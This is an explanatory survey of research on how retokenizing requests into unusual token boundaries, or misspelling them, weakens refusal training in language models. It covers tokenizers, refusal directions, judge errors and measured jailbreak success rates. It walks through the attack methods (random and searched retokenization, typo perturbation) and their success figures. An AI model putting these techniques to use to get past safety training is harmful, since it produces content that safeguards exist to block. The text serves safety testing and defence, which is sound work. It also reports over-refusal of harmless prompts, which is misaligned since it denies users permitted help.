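# How Token Boundaries Weaken the Safety Training of Language Models

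## How text becomes tokens and how models learn to refuse

A language model reads text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that often correspond to a word or part of a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, using text that the tokenizer has split in its usual way. A model that refuses a request may still answer it if someone misspells a few words or splits the same text into different tokens.

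In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) tested OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on a set of harmful requests. The model gave no unsafe answers when the requests were spelled normally, but 19.5% of its answers were unsafe after the researchers replaced eight characters at random in each request. Several explanations could account for this increase. The model may have failed to detect the harmful requests because the damaged words reached it as fragments. It may have detected the harm but still not refused. Or the program that graded the answers may have misclassified confused text as compliance. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of tokenizers, refusal training and graders.

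### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models tokenize text with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way of compressing data (*Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, 2025). In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to translation systems, whose vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words had no entry for most names and compounds. With a vocabulary of pieces of words, a system could spell out words that weren't in its training data.

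Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* illustrates the procedure with a toy corpus that contains "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. The starting vocabulary is the letters in these words, which are b, g, h, n, p, s and u. The program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens within each word, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and counts again.

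| Round | Most frequent pair | Count | Runner-up | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | p + u (17) | ug |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | h + ug (15) | un |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | p + un (12) | hug |

The first round merges u + g, the most frequent pair, which occurs 10 times in "hug", 5 times in "pug" and 5 times in "hugs", for a total of 20. This merge changes later counts. For example, p + u drops from 17 to 12 because the u in "pug" is now part of "ug". A fourth round would produce "pun". The vocabulary size equals the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges, and the developer stops the process when it reaches the desired size.

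The tokenizer splits each word of a new text into characters and applies the learned merges in the order it learned them, with no further counting. "Bug" becomes [b, ug]. "Unhug" passes through [u, n, h, ug] and [un, h, ug] and ends as [un, hug], which happens to match the grammar of the word, although the procedure does not use grammatical rules. If "hug" is mistyped as "hgu", no merge applies, so a word that normally takes one token takes three. Fragmentation is the splitting of a word into more tokens than its usual spelling needs.

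A letter missing from the corpus, such as the m in "mug", has no token in this toy version. Many real tokenizers avoid this gap by starting from the 256 possible bytes instead of letters, so they can encode any character in any script. WordPiece, a close relative of BPE, divides each pair's frequency by the product of its two parts' frequencies, which favours merging parts that seldom occur separately, as the companion page *WordPiece tokenization* explains. Unigram instead starts from a large vocabulary and prunes it, then splits new text into the most probable sequence of the remaining tokens.

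### One text, many token sequences

A BPE tokenizer always splits the same text the same way, and that split is called the canonical tokenization. The vocabulary usually allows other splits, called non-canonical tokenizations. The ten toy tokens can also spell "hug" as [h, ug] or [h, u, g], but not as [hu, g], because "hu" never became a token. Replacing the canonical tokenization with a non-canonical one, without changing the text, is called retokenization. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives a real example from Meta's Llama 3, whose tokenizer splits "penguin" into [p, enguin] although its vocabulary also allows [peng, uin].

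Counting the possibilities is easy if every substring is a token. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap either gets a cut or does not, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations. For the four-character string "_cat", where the underscore stands for the space before the word, that makes 2³ = 8:

- no cut: [_cat]
- one cut: [_, cat], [_c, at], [_ca, t]
- two cuts: [_, c, at], [_, ca, t], [_c, a, t]
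- three cuts: [_, c, a, t]

Real vocabularies lack many substrings, so an exact count needs a recurrence. Let N(i) be the number of ways to spell the first i characters, with N(0) = 1. N(i) is the sum of N(j) over every earlier position j for which characters j+1 through i form a token. For "hugs" in the toy vocabulary, N(1) through N(4) are 1, 1, 3 and 3, so the word has three tokenizations. Geh and colleagues use a graph with the same structure, in which each node is a position in the text, each edge is a token, and each path from start to end is one tokenization. Missing substrings remove edges from the graph, but the number of paths still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

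An evaluator also needs to measure how far a tokenization is from the canonical one. Wolf and colleagues use depth, the number of tokens beyond the canonical number, so [h, u, g] has depth 2. But [peng, uin] has depth 0 because it has two tokens, like the canonical [p, enguin], even though the two sequences share no token. Sorting test results by depth alone will therefore group some altered inputs with unaltered ones. The edit distance that Geh and colleagues use counts inserted tokens but not deleted ones, so the distance between [peng, uin] and [p, enguin] is 2.

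Training covers almost none of these sequences except the canonical one. The exception, as Wolf and colleagues point out, is when a model trains on its own output, which may occasionally contain a non-canonical sequence. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that, in practice, models give a text's canonical tokenization the highest probability, and that this probability is very close to the total over all the text's tokenizations. Models can still read many tokenizations that were absent from their training, but they refuse less reliably on some of them.

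### From predicting text to refusing requests

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning then turns it into an assistant by training it on pairs of instructions and good responses. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually compute the training error on the response tokens alone. The model therefore learns to respond to instructions without learning to write in their style.

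A further stage, preference optimization, trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimization is still the standard sequence. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, describes a model trained this way, after which its developers averaged the weights of several checkpoints.

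Refusal training adds harmful requests to these same stages. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model first learns from written examples and then generates several answers to each harmful prompt. If these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the chosen response and the unsafe answer the rejected one. The training data also need plenty of ordinary instructions. Without them, almost all short task requests would be paired with refusals, and a model could learn to decline anything short.

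*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports this problem in a model trained to refuse in Hausa. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO reduced this to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. The test covered only one language and one set of prompts, so it does not establish how general the effect is. However, the result is consistent with the design of DPO, which trains the model on paired refusals and answers and so gives it evidence about when to refuse.

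OpenAI has since moved away from a choice between refusing and complying. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training for GPT-5 that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards help within safety limits, so the model may give a partial answer or suggest something safer. A tester who checks only whether the model refused will therefore miss other acceptable responses.

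Geh and colleagues reviewed the usual safety techniques, including supervised fine-tuning, preference training and adversarial testing, and found none that accounts for non-canonical tokenizations, which split text at different token boundaries than the tokenizer normally would.

### The chat template and the refusal direction

Chat models use a chat template that wraps the user's message in special tokens, which are reserved symbols that mark the structure of the conversation. Typically, one token opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the assistant's reply. The template can also carry settings; for example, *EngGPT2* uses control tokens to select the model's reasoning language.

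The template tokens after the request turned out to be a good place to look for refusal. At that point the model has processed the whole request and has written none of its reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the activations there, meaning the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes on to the next. They did this for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group, and subtracted:

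r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

Each combination of layer and template position gives one candidate for r. The researchers tested the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept the one that best caused refusal when added and prevented it when removed, while changing other behaviour as little as possible. They found such a refusal direction in all 13 chat models they examined, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. With it removed, the models answered many harmful requests that they had refused before. These interventions show that the direction affects refusal and is not merely correlated with it.

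Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons or because the request was too vague. The directions differed, but steering along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) identified two directions in Gemma-2-9B-IT, about 75 degrees apart. Suppressing the features aligned with either direction selectively reduced refusals in that direction's category.

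Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal separately, at the template tokens that follow (summarised in *Minionese*, 2026). A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. Refusal rates look the same whether an altered input degrades the harmfulness signal or leaves it intact but stops it from producing a refusal. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), these two failures need different repairs. If the signal is intact, the repair belongs in the step that turns it into a refusal. If the signal is degraded, the model needs more or better safety data.

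### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the usual explanation for why refusal can fail on an input that the model can still read. In *Jailbroken*, a study of GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, they argued that pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does. A model therefore learns to understand and follow requests in kinds of input to which its safety training does not carry over. They called this mismatched generalization. They also argued that making models larger might worsen it, because the models would gain abilities on new kinds of input while the safety data stayed the same.

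Retokenization, as Wolf and colleagues observe, is an unusually clean way to move a request outside the safety data, because every byte of the text stays the same. Most other ways alter the wording, so one can argue that the model faced a somewhat different request. Misspelling falls in between, since it changes both the tokens and the text, but a human reader would usually see the same request.

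The label describes a pattern without identifying its cause. It applies only when the model can still understand the altered input but no longer refuses it. Testers tend to check only for the missing refusal, which is weak evidence about safety training if the model can't make sense of the input. Wei and colleagues allowed for this by grading each reply as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, but many later evaluations dropped the "unclear" grade.

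### Measuring refusal, and how the measures err

The common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when it should refuse. This definition doesn't specify how many attempts are allowed per request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, note that many studies sample up to K replies per request and record a success if any one of them succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 0.01, that is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90 attempts on the same model. A test that compares the best result from hundreds of tokenizations per request with a single canonical attempt has the same problem, because the extra attempts alone can raise the success rate.

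The definition also leaves open what counts as an answer. The cheapest method searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and treats everything else as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a stricter score along with 313 test prompts. A second language model, acting as judge, decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

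score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply with 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal gets 0, and so does a reply that says nothing specific or convincing.

Souly and colleagues compared their judge, StrongREJECT, and seven other methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Phrase matching overrated the replies by 0.484 on average, nearly half the scale, compared with 0.012 for StrongREJECT. It also tended to rank the attack methods in the opposite order from the human ratings, with a correlation of −0.39. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger gap when they tested requests translated into languages with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching and 2.7% by a judge with the StrongREJECT instructions. When they read 50 of the replies, they found that 31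 only translated the request back into English. Heavily fragmented prompts seem likely to produce similar replies, which contain neither a refusal nor an answer.

Better judges also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked several against 6,642 human labels and found them close to chance on replies to attacks. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on a measure of how well it separates harmful replies from harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance. The sample was difficult because people labelled only replies that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. The figures therefore don't describe accuracy on plain refusals, but they do apply to the replies that determine a reported success rate. Polling several judges did not help much, because the judges often made the same mistakes. The study suggests multiplying the success rate by the judge's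 precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful replies that the judge missed.

Misses outnumbered false alarms in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), where two experts labelled 270 replies and found that the judge had missed 26 violations and raised 10 false alarms. *SARSteer* (2025) found the reverse in 500 replies, with 43 false alarms and 3 misses. In all 43 cases, the model had refused and then explained the danger or offered a legitimate alternative, and the judge had flagged the reply because of its topic. The direction of the error thus depends on the judge and the kind of reply, so a correction from one study can't safely be applied to another. A tester has to label by hand a sample of replies to both the ordinary and the altered inputs.

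A model that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score, even from a perfect judge of harmful replies, so testers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They often use XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which resemble unsafe ones on the surface. On these prompts, Wolf and colleagues recorded a refusal rate of 6.5% for OLMo-2-7B before any repair. They identified refusals by their opening words, which works for stock refusals but can miss those worded differently.

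## Testing the same text under different token boundaries

Retokenizing a request changes its token boundaries without changing its wording or meaning, so it can show whether a model's refusal depends on how the tokenizer split the text.

Wolf and colleagues express this as a factorization. Let x be a text and t one of the token sequences that spell it. The probability that a model assigns to the pair has two factors:

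P(x, t) = P(x) P(t | x)

A text x can be split into many different token sequences. P(x) is the text's total probability across all of them, and P(t | x) is the share that falls on a particular sequence t. In a trained model, nearly all of the probability falls on the canonical tokenization, which is the one the tokenizer normally produces. Most attacks on refusal use an unusual text with its canonical tokenization, whereas retokenization keeps an ordinary text and uses a t whose share is close to zero. The right response to a request depends only on x, which stays the same, so a consistent change in the model's behaviour must come from t.

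### Designing the test

The tester has to send token IDs to the model instead of text. If the tester sends text, the tokenizer splits it in the canonical way, and the test no longer measures the effect of different boundaries. The tester can confirm that the text has not changed by decoding the altered sequence and comparing it with the original text byte by byte.

Depth and the edit distance of Geh and colleagues both measure the size of a retokenization. Zheng and colleagues instead use a length ratio, the new number of tokens divided by the canonical number. The measures can disagree:

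| Canonical | Retokenized | Depth | Edit distance | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [hug] | [h, ug] | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| [hug] | [h, u, g] | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| [p, enguin] | [peng, uin] | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Geh and colleagues also give a shortcut that compares the positions of the cuts, but it produces a distance of 1 for "penguin", while counting insertions produces 2. So distances from different studies are comparable only if the researchers counted the same way.

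The way a program draws random retokenizations also affects the result. The toy vocabulary allows three tokenizations of "hugs": [hug, s], [h, ug, s] and [h, u, g, s]. A program that picks the first token by a coin flip between "hug" and "h" will produce [hug, s] half the time. To give each tokenization an equal chance, the program has to weight each token by the number of ways to finish the word after it, which is one for "hug" and two for "h". Geh and colleagues sample this way from their graph of tokenizations.

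Methods of random retokenization differ in how severely they fragment a text. Most of a text's tokenizations lie far from the canonical one, so a uniform sample consists mainly of heavily fragmented sequences. In tests by Wolf and colleagues, uniform sampling made prompts 3.62 times as long on average, while StochasTok made them only 1.28 times as long. Zheng and colleagues used a third method, which only splits canonical tokens further and so can never produce [peng, uin].

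A retokenization test needs several comparisons, because each one isolates a different effect:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, canonical and random | The general effect of unusual boundaries on refusal |
| Harmful requests, random and searched, at the same depth | The extra effect of choosing boundaries that weaken refusal |
| Harmless questions, canonical and random | The loss of understanding |
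| Canonical and non-canonical sequences of nearly equal length | The effect of boundaries apart from length |

The canonical baseline needs the same decoding settings and number of replies per request as the altered conditions. The tester should also retokenize only the user's text, not the chat template, because a damaged template can change a model's behaviour by itself.

### How much understanding survives

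Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 11 multiple-choice and 9 short-answer benchmarks. They compared each model's score under canonical tokenization with its scores when the prompts were retokenized at random or split into single characters. The table gives the share of the canonical score that each model kept, averaged over the 20 benchmarks.

| Model | Random retokenization | Single characters |
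|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

None of these models had trained on prompts split this way, so the first two rows show considerable understanding. The models also wrote their answers in canonical tokens, even when the prompt contained none. Performance generally fell as the text was split into smaller pieces.

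The averages overstate how well OLMo-2-7B handled random retokenization. Its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 77.0% to 39.6%, which counts as keeping 51% of its score. But most of these questions have four options, so guessing alone gives about 25%. OLMo-2-7B kept only about 28% of its advantage over guessing, while Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 76.2% to 62.1%, kept about 72%. This matters for safety testing because Wolf and colleagues measured refusal most closely in OLMo-2-7B. When this model fails to refuse a fragmented request, there is a serious possibility that it misread the request.

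Geh and colleagues found a similar decline in a much smaller test of 15 questions, with 128 tokenizations at each distance from the canonical one. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew, with no sudden drop near the canonical tokenization, so models could usually still understand a prompt whose tokenization was only mildly altered.

Unusual token boundaries can even improve a model's accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at counting letters in a word rose from 66.5% to 73.5% when it received the word as single characters. Its accuracy at matching code to a description of its function also rose, from 68.6% to 82.9%. The largest gain was in arithmetic on ten-digit numbers. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes [100, 000, 0]. Grouping them from the right, as [1, 000, 000], raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%. Prompts full of numbers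 or code are therefore a poor choice for measuring how much understanding a model loses under unusual boundaries, since a gain from better grouping can hide a loss elsewhere.

### Why instruction-tuned models cope

Zheng and colleagues traced this robustness to instruction tuning. They took versions of two model families from successive stages of training, gave them open-ended instructions split into single characters, and checked the spelling, grammar and quality of the replies. The base models wrote near-nonsense, including non-words such as "haviin", and at most 31.7% of their words appeared in a list of 10,000 common English words. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

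To find out which part of fine-tuning was responsible, the researchers trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, several times, changing one thing each time. The spelling score changed little when they computed the training error over the instruction as well as the response, or when they replaced the chat template with a plain "Question" and "Answer" format. But it dropped from 0.786 to 0.070 when they removed the template and ran the instruction and response together, and it was only 0.181 when they kept the template but filled both turns with pieces of a single response. The model needed training on an instruction and a separate reply, with a marked boundary between them.

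The proposed explanation is that models read non-canonical tokens as misspelled text. A base model continues a text in the style it finds, so it continues the apparent misspellings. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write a fluent reply whatever the instruction looks like. Zheng and colleagues checked this with two tests on Llama-3.1-8B. They first asked each model to repeat a retokenized word with any typos corrected. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%, so both could usually recognise the word. They then showed the models a real misspelling beside a correctly spelled but retokenized word and asked which one contained the error. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

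The second test is weaker evidence than the first. A model that treated both words as misspelled would score near 50%, but so would a model that was bad at spotting misspellings. The garbled replies of the base models make the first explanation more plausible. If it is right, tests with retokenized prompts and tests with misspelled prompts should expose some of the same weaknesses.

Instruction tuning thus teaches a model to answer fluently when the prompt looks damaged. When the request is harmful, that ability is useful only if the model still refuses.

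### How much refusal survives

Geh and colleagues first measured refusal at different distances from the canonical tokenization. They took one request for malicious software, drew 16 tokenizations at each distance, generated 32 replies to each, and scored the replies on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. Replies to the canonical tokenization tended to score lowest in all three models tested: Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and OLMo 2 with 7 billion.

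Llama 3's scores rose with distance and then fell, while OLMo 2's tended to keep rising. Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 gradually lost the meaning of the request, so that at large distances it neither refused nor gave a useful answer. A tester who tried only the most extreme fragmentation could miss the range where the model is least safe. However, the curves come from a single request, and another might produce a different shape.

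The researchers then used a search that makes small changes to a tokenization and keeps those that make a compliant opening to the reply more likely. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the search raised the average StrongREJECT score from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma 2, and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo 2. These averages combine how often a model answered with how good its answers were, so they are not the share of requests answered. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the harmfulness of replies from 1 to 5, and the share of Llama 3's replies rated 5 rose from 1.1% to 23.7%.

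On two smaller sets of requests, the canonical scores were already well above zero. Llama 3 scored 0.272 on the 45 MasterKey requests before any retokenization and 0.451 after the search. The cause of an unsafe answer is easier to establish on AdvBench because the model refuses almost every request there in its canonical form.

These results compare a searched tokenization with the canonical one, so they do not show how much of the increase needed a search and how much any heavy fragmentation would have caused. Wolf and colleagues also reported results for random tokenization, but only for OLMo-2-7B. They used 200 AdvBench requests and judged the replies with a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B. The table gives the share of unsafe replies when the model always chose its most probable next token.

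| Model | Canonical | Random, 21 to 40 added tokens | After search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0% | 22.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.0% | – | 32.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 3.0% | – | 38.5% |

For OLMo-2-7B, random cuts alone produced more than half the unsafe rate that the search did. Heavy fragmentation generally weakens this model's refusal, and the search weakens it further. Wolf and colleagues found the same pattern when they probed the network's activations.

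The gap between 22.8% for random tokenizations and 40.0% for the search may come partly from differences in depth, because the researchers grouped the random tokenizations by a range of depths. The random figure is also a rate per attempt. If every attempt had an independent 22.8% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed in 1 − 0.772² = 40.4% of cases, about as often as the search. The true figure for two attempts is probably lower, since some requests are likely to fail repeatedly. Even so, a person willing to try several random tokenizations may not need a search.

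Errors by the judge, Llama-Guard, also make the exact size of the effect uncertain. One person labelled 56 replies that Llama-Guard had marked as unsafe and found that 39 complied with a harmful request, a precision of about 70%. Of the rest, nine did not address the request, seven were refusals and one was degenerate text. If the same precision applied to the 40.0% figure, the corrected rate would be about 28%. This is only a rough guide, because the sample is small and predates a correction to the experiment. A second judge, the HarmBench classifier, also gave lower rates than Llama-Guard in every condition. By either measure, the rate is still above the canonical rate of zero.

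Wolf and colleagues had first run the search with existing code that mishandled OLMo's chat template in two ways. It generated replies without opening an assistant turn, and it left a newline out of the template during the search. The unsafe rate was 56.5% with these faults and 40.0% with the correct template. A tester who had deliberately changed only the token boundaries would have attributed the whole 56.5% to that change.

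### A few cuts do most of the damage

Refusal rates give a yes-or-no result for each reply, which hides small effects. To measure the effect of a single cut, Wolf and colleagues used the probability of a fixed continuation. They took a sentence, split one of its tokens in two, and calculated how much harder the continuation became to predict:

Δ = −log P(continuation | split sentence) + log P(continuation | canonical sentence)

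Δ is in nats because the logarithms are natural. A positive Δ means the split made the continuation less probable, and each additional nat divides its probability by about 2.7.

Across all 526 possible splits in 20 constructed sentences, the median change on the base version of OLMo-2-7B was +0.11 nats, which lowers the probability of the continuation by about 10%. In 39.2% of cases, the split made the continuation slightly easier to predict. The largest change, +4.02 nats, came from splitting "river" into [riv, er] in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" and made the continuation about 56 times less probable. Among the splits that made the continuation harder to predict, the tenth with the largest effects accounted for a third of the total increase.

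The splits that matter are hard to identify in advance. Wolf and colleagues tried to predict the effect of a split from seven features, including the token's frequency, its length and the position of the cut. The sentence a split came from explained 17.9% of the variation, and adding all seven features raised this only to 21.0%. A simple rule such as "rare words are fragile" would therefore miss most of the sensitive positions. The type of text made some difference, with a median effect of 0.13 nats in Wikipedia prose and 0.29 nats in computer code.

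The researchers also added splits one at a time, up to a depth of 20, along 50 random paths for each of 16 sentences. On average, every sentence's continuation became harder to predict, but at very different rates. Of the variation, 36% came from a rise common to all the sentences, 43% from differences between sentences and 21% from the choice of splits within a sentence. In nine sentences each new split had a larger effect than the last, in four it had a smaller effect, and in three there was no clear trend.

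The effect varies more between sentences than between tokenizations of the same sentence. For the same number of tests, 500 prompts with one random retokenization each will therefore usually give a better estimate of the average effect than ten prompts with 50 each. Testing many retokenizations of one prompt is useful for finding the worst case for that request.

These measurements come from a base model and harmless sentences, so they do not transfer directly to refusal. When Wolf and colleagues repeated the splits on instruction-tuned models, sensitivity was still uneven, but the sensitive positions had moved. Fine-tuning preserved only about 10% of the base model's pattern in Olmo-3, and 30% to 44% in OLMo-2 and Tulu-3.

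A request's canonical result also doesn't show how fragile that result is. Wolf and colleagues tested how well different measures predicted which requests the search would succeed on, using a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The strength of the model's refusal of the canonical request scored 0.485. Measures of the request's sensitivity to single splits did slightly better, at 0.62 to 0.64. They calculated these scores before correcting the template and have not recalculated them, so the exact values may change. For now, a firm refusal of the canonical request is not a reason to skip testing the retokenized one.

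### Differences between languages

Most of this evidence comes from English, which tokenizers handle unusually well. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested models on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and reading, covering 27 languages. Random retokenization hurt Llama-3.1-8B the most, lowering its average score by 23.7% relative to its score with canonical tokenization. Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. When the text was split into single characters, the three models lost 41.0%, 16.1% and 20.9%, respectively.

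Zheng and colleagues had found a 12.3% loss for the same Llama model in English, about half as large. Language may not explain the whole gap, because the benchmarks and sampling methods also differ. But Ghosh and Jyothi also saw large differences between languages within their own tests. As the cuts became finer, Llama's scores dropped substantially in German, French and Portuguese but were more stable in English. Qwen's scores stayed close to the canonical level in English but fell further in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian.

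Ghosh and Jyothi connect these differences to fragmentation in the canonical tokenization. Languages with a small share of a tokenizer's fixed vocabulary get more tokens per word, and the more fragmented languages were more sensitive to retokenization. Within English, questions with more fragmented canonical tokenizations were also more likely to fail after retokenization, even after accounting for whether the model had answered the canonical version correctly. The estimated effect was similar in Chinese but much weaker in Basque and Italian. Fragmentation seems to explain part of the differences between languages. The amount of training data in each language may also contribute, and the study does not separate the two.

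A retokenized prompt is usually longer than the original, and length alone could harm performance. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one benchmark using only retokenizations within 5% of the canonical length. Among sequences up to 5% longer than the canonical one, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic. It was nearly unchanged in English, at 87.9% compared with 88.0%, and rose slightly in French. The average loss over the 24 languages with results was about 2.8 percentage points. Boundaries therefore matter apart from length, at least in some languages. The test cannot show how much of the larger losses came from length, because a sequence of nearly canonical length may also contain fewer changed boundaries.

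Retokenization tests cannot give a meaningful result for some combinations of language and tokenizer. Qwen's tokenizer splits Gujarati almost into single characters, which leaves very few other ways to tokenize a sentence. Averaged on a log scale, each sentence had about 10¹·¹ tokenizations, or roughly 13, while Gemma's tokenizer allowed about 10⁵⁹·⁷ for the same sentences. Qwen's Gujarati score hardly changed under retokenization, but there were few other tokenizations to test. Ghosh and Jyothi left such languages out of their main comparison. Safety testers should also count the available tokenizations before concluding that a model is robust in a given language.

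The study measured accuracy, not refusal. A model whose understanding drops more in Hungarian than in English might give fewer useful answers to harmful requests in Hungarian, or it might fail to recognise them as harmful and refuse less often. The accuracy figures are compatible with both.

### Larger models

Larger models appear to understand retokenized text somewhat better. Ghosh and Jyothi compared three sizes of Qwen3. On a reading test, random retokenization lowered scores by 14.6% for the model with 4 billion parameters, 12.0% for the one with 8 billion and 10.8% for the one with 14 billion. On mathematical word problems, the losses were 21.1%, 19.9% and 16.2%. The smallest model's multiple-choice results were unusable because it often didn't reply with a single letter as instructed, so its higher scores on two of those benchmarks after retokenization are weak evidence about its understanding.

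Zheng and colleagues had also found that the model with the best canonical scores lost the least performance. But general ability does not guarantee that a model will tolerate unusual token boundaries. Gemma-3-12B had higher canonical scores than Qwen3-8B in the multilingual tests but lost more when the text was split into single characters.

None of these comparisons covers refusal. The refusal tests by Geh and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues used models of up to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model has. A larger model's better understanding could help it recognise a fragmented harmful request, but it could also help the model answer one competently if its refusal training does not carry over. Wei and colleagues described this risk as mismatched generalization. The unsafe rates of small models are therefore not enough to predict how a larger one would behave,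 and whoever runs the larger model has to repeat the test on it.

### Who can choose the tokens

Retokenization requires control over the token IDs that enter the model. People have this control if they run an open model on their own computer or use a hosted model whose interface accepts token IDs. People who type into an ordinary chat window do not, because the provider's tokenizer converts their text into canonical tokens.

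The search also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to possible replies, and many commercial providers restrict access to them. Geh and colleagues therefore consider the attack of limited use against closed models. Wolf and colleagues point out that hiding the probabilities is not enough if the interface still accepts token numbers, because random retokenization doesn't require the probabilities and succeeded on 22.8% of attempts.

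A provider can accept only text, or convert incoming tokens back into text and tokenize them again. Accepting only text stops customers from submitting tokens directly, which some do for fine-tuning and computing text embeddings. Converting and retokenizing can lose information, because some vocabularies contain different tokens that spell the same string. Gemma 2, for example, has two tokens for the letter "q". Neither option protects an open model, because its users can remove the conversion step.

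Unusual boundaries can also arise without an attacker. Ghosh and Jyothi note that developers sometimes change a tokenizer after pretraining, for example by removing tokens to save memory or by adapting the vocabulary to a new language. The revised tokenizer may split ordinary text in ways that were rare or absent in the model's training. If a model refuses less reliably after such a change, comparing the old and new tokenizations of the same requests is a sensible early check.

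A user who can send only text, as in a chat window, can still influence the tokens by changing a word's spelling, which changes how the tokenizer splits it.

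## Testing misspelled and phonetically spelled text

Unlike retokenization, misspelling requires only the ability to type, and many people do it by accident. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 40% of the inputs people send to language models contain typing or grammatical errors. A weakness to altered spelling can therefore appear in ordinary chats, even without an attacker.

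Such a failure is also harder to interpret, because a typo changes both the text and the tokens, and either could have changed the model's behaviour. In the toy vocabulary, "hugs" takes two tokens, [hug, s], and the typo "hgus" takes four, [h, g, u, s]. Retokenizing the correct spelling as [h, u, g, s] also gives four tokens but leaves the text unchanged.

The extra tokens add up over a whole prompt. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a school maths problem that grew from 48 tokens to 63 after a few keyboard errors. The model correctly answered 14 on the clean version, but on the misspelled version it answered 4, a number copied from the question.

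Unlike retokenization, a misspelling can also change what a text means. David and colleagues had a language model compare original prompts with altered ones, and it judged the intent to be the same in 94.6% of pairs. A tester should check the other pairs by hand before counting them as failures of refusal.

### Altering safety-related words

*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Liu and Wu, 2026) proposed that models fail to refuse misspelled requests because BPE breaks safety-related words into fragments, and the models' safety training contained no requests fragmented in this way. The paper tested this explanation on Qwen-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

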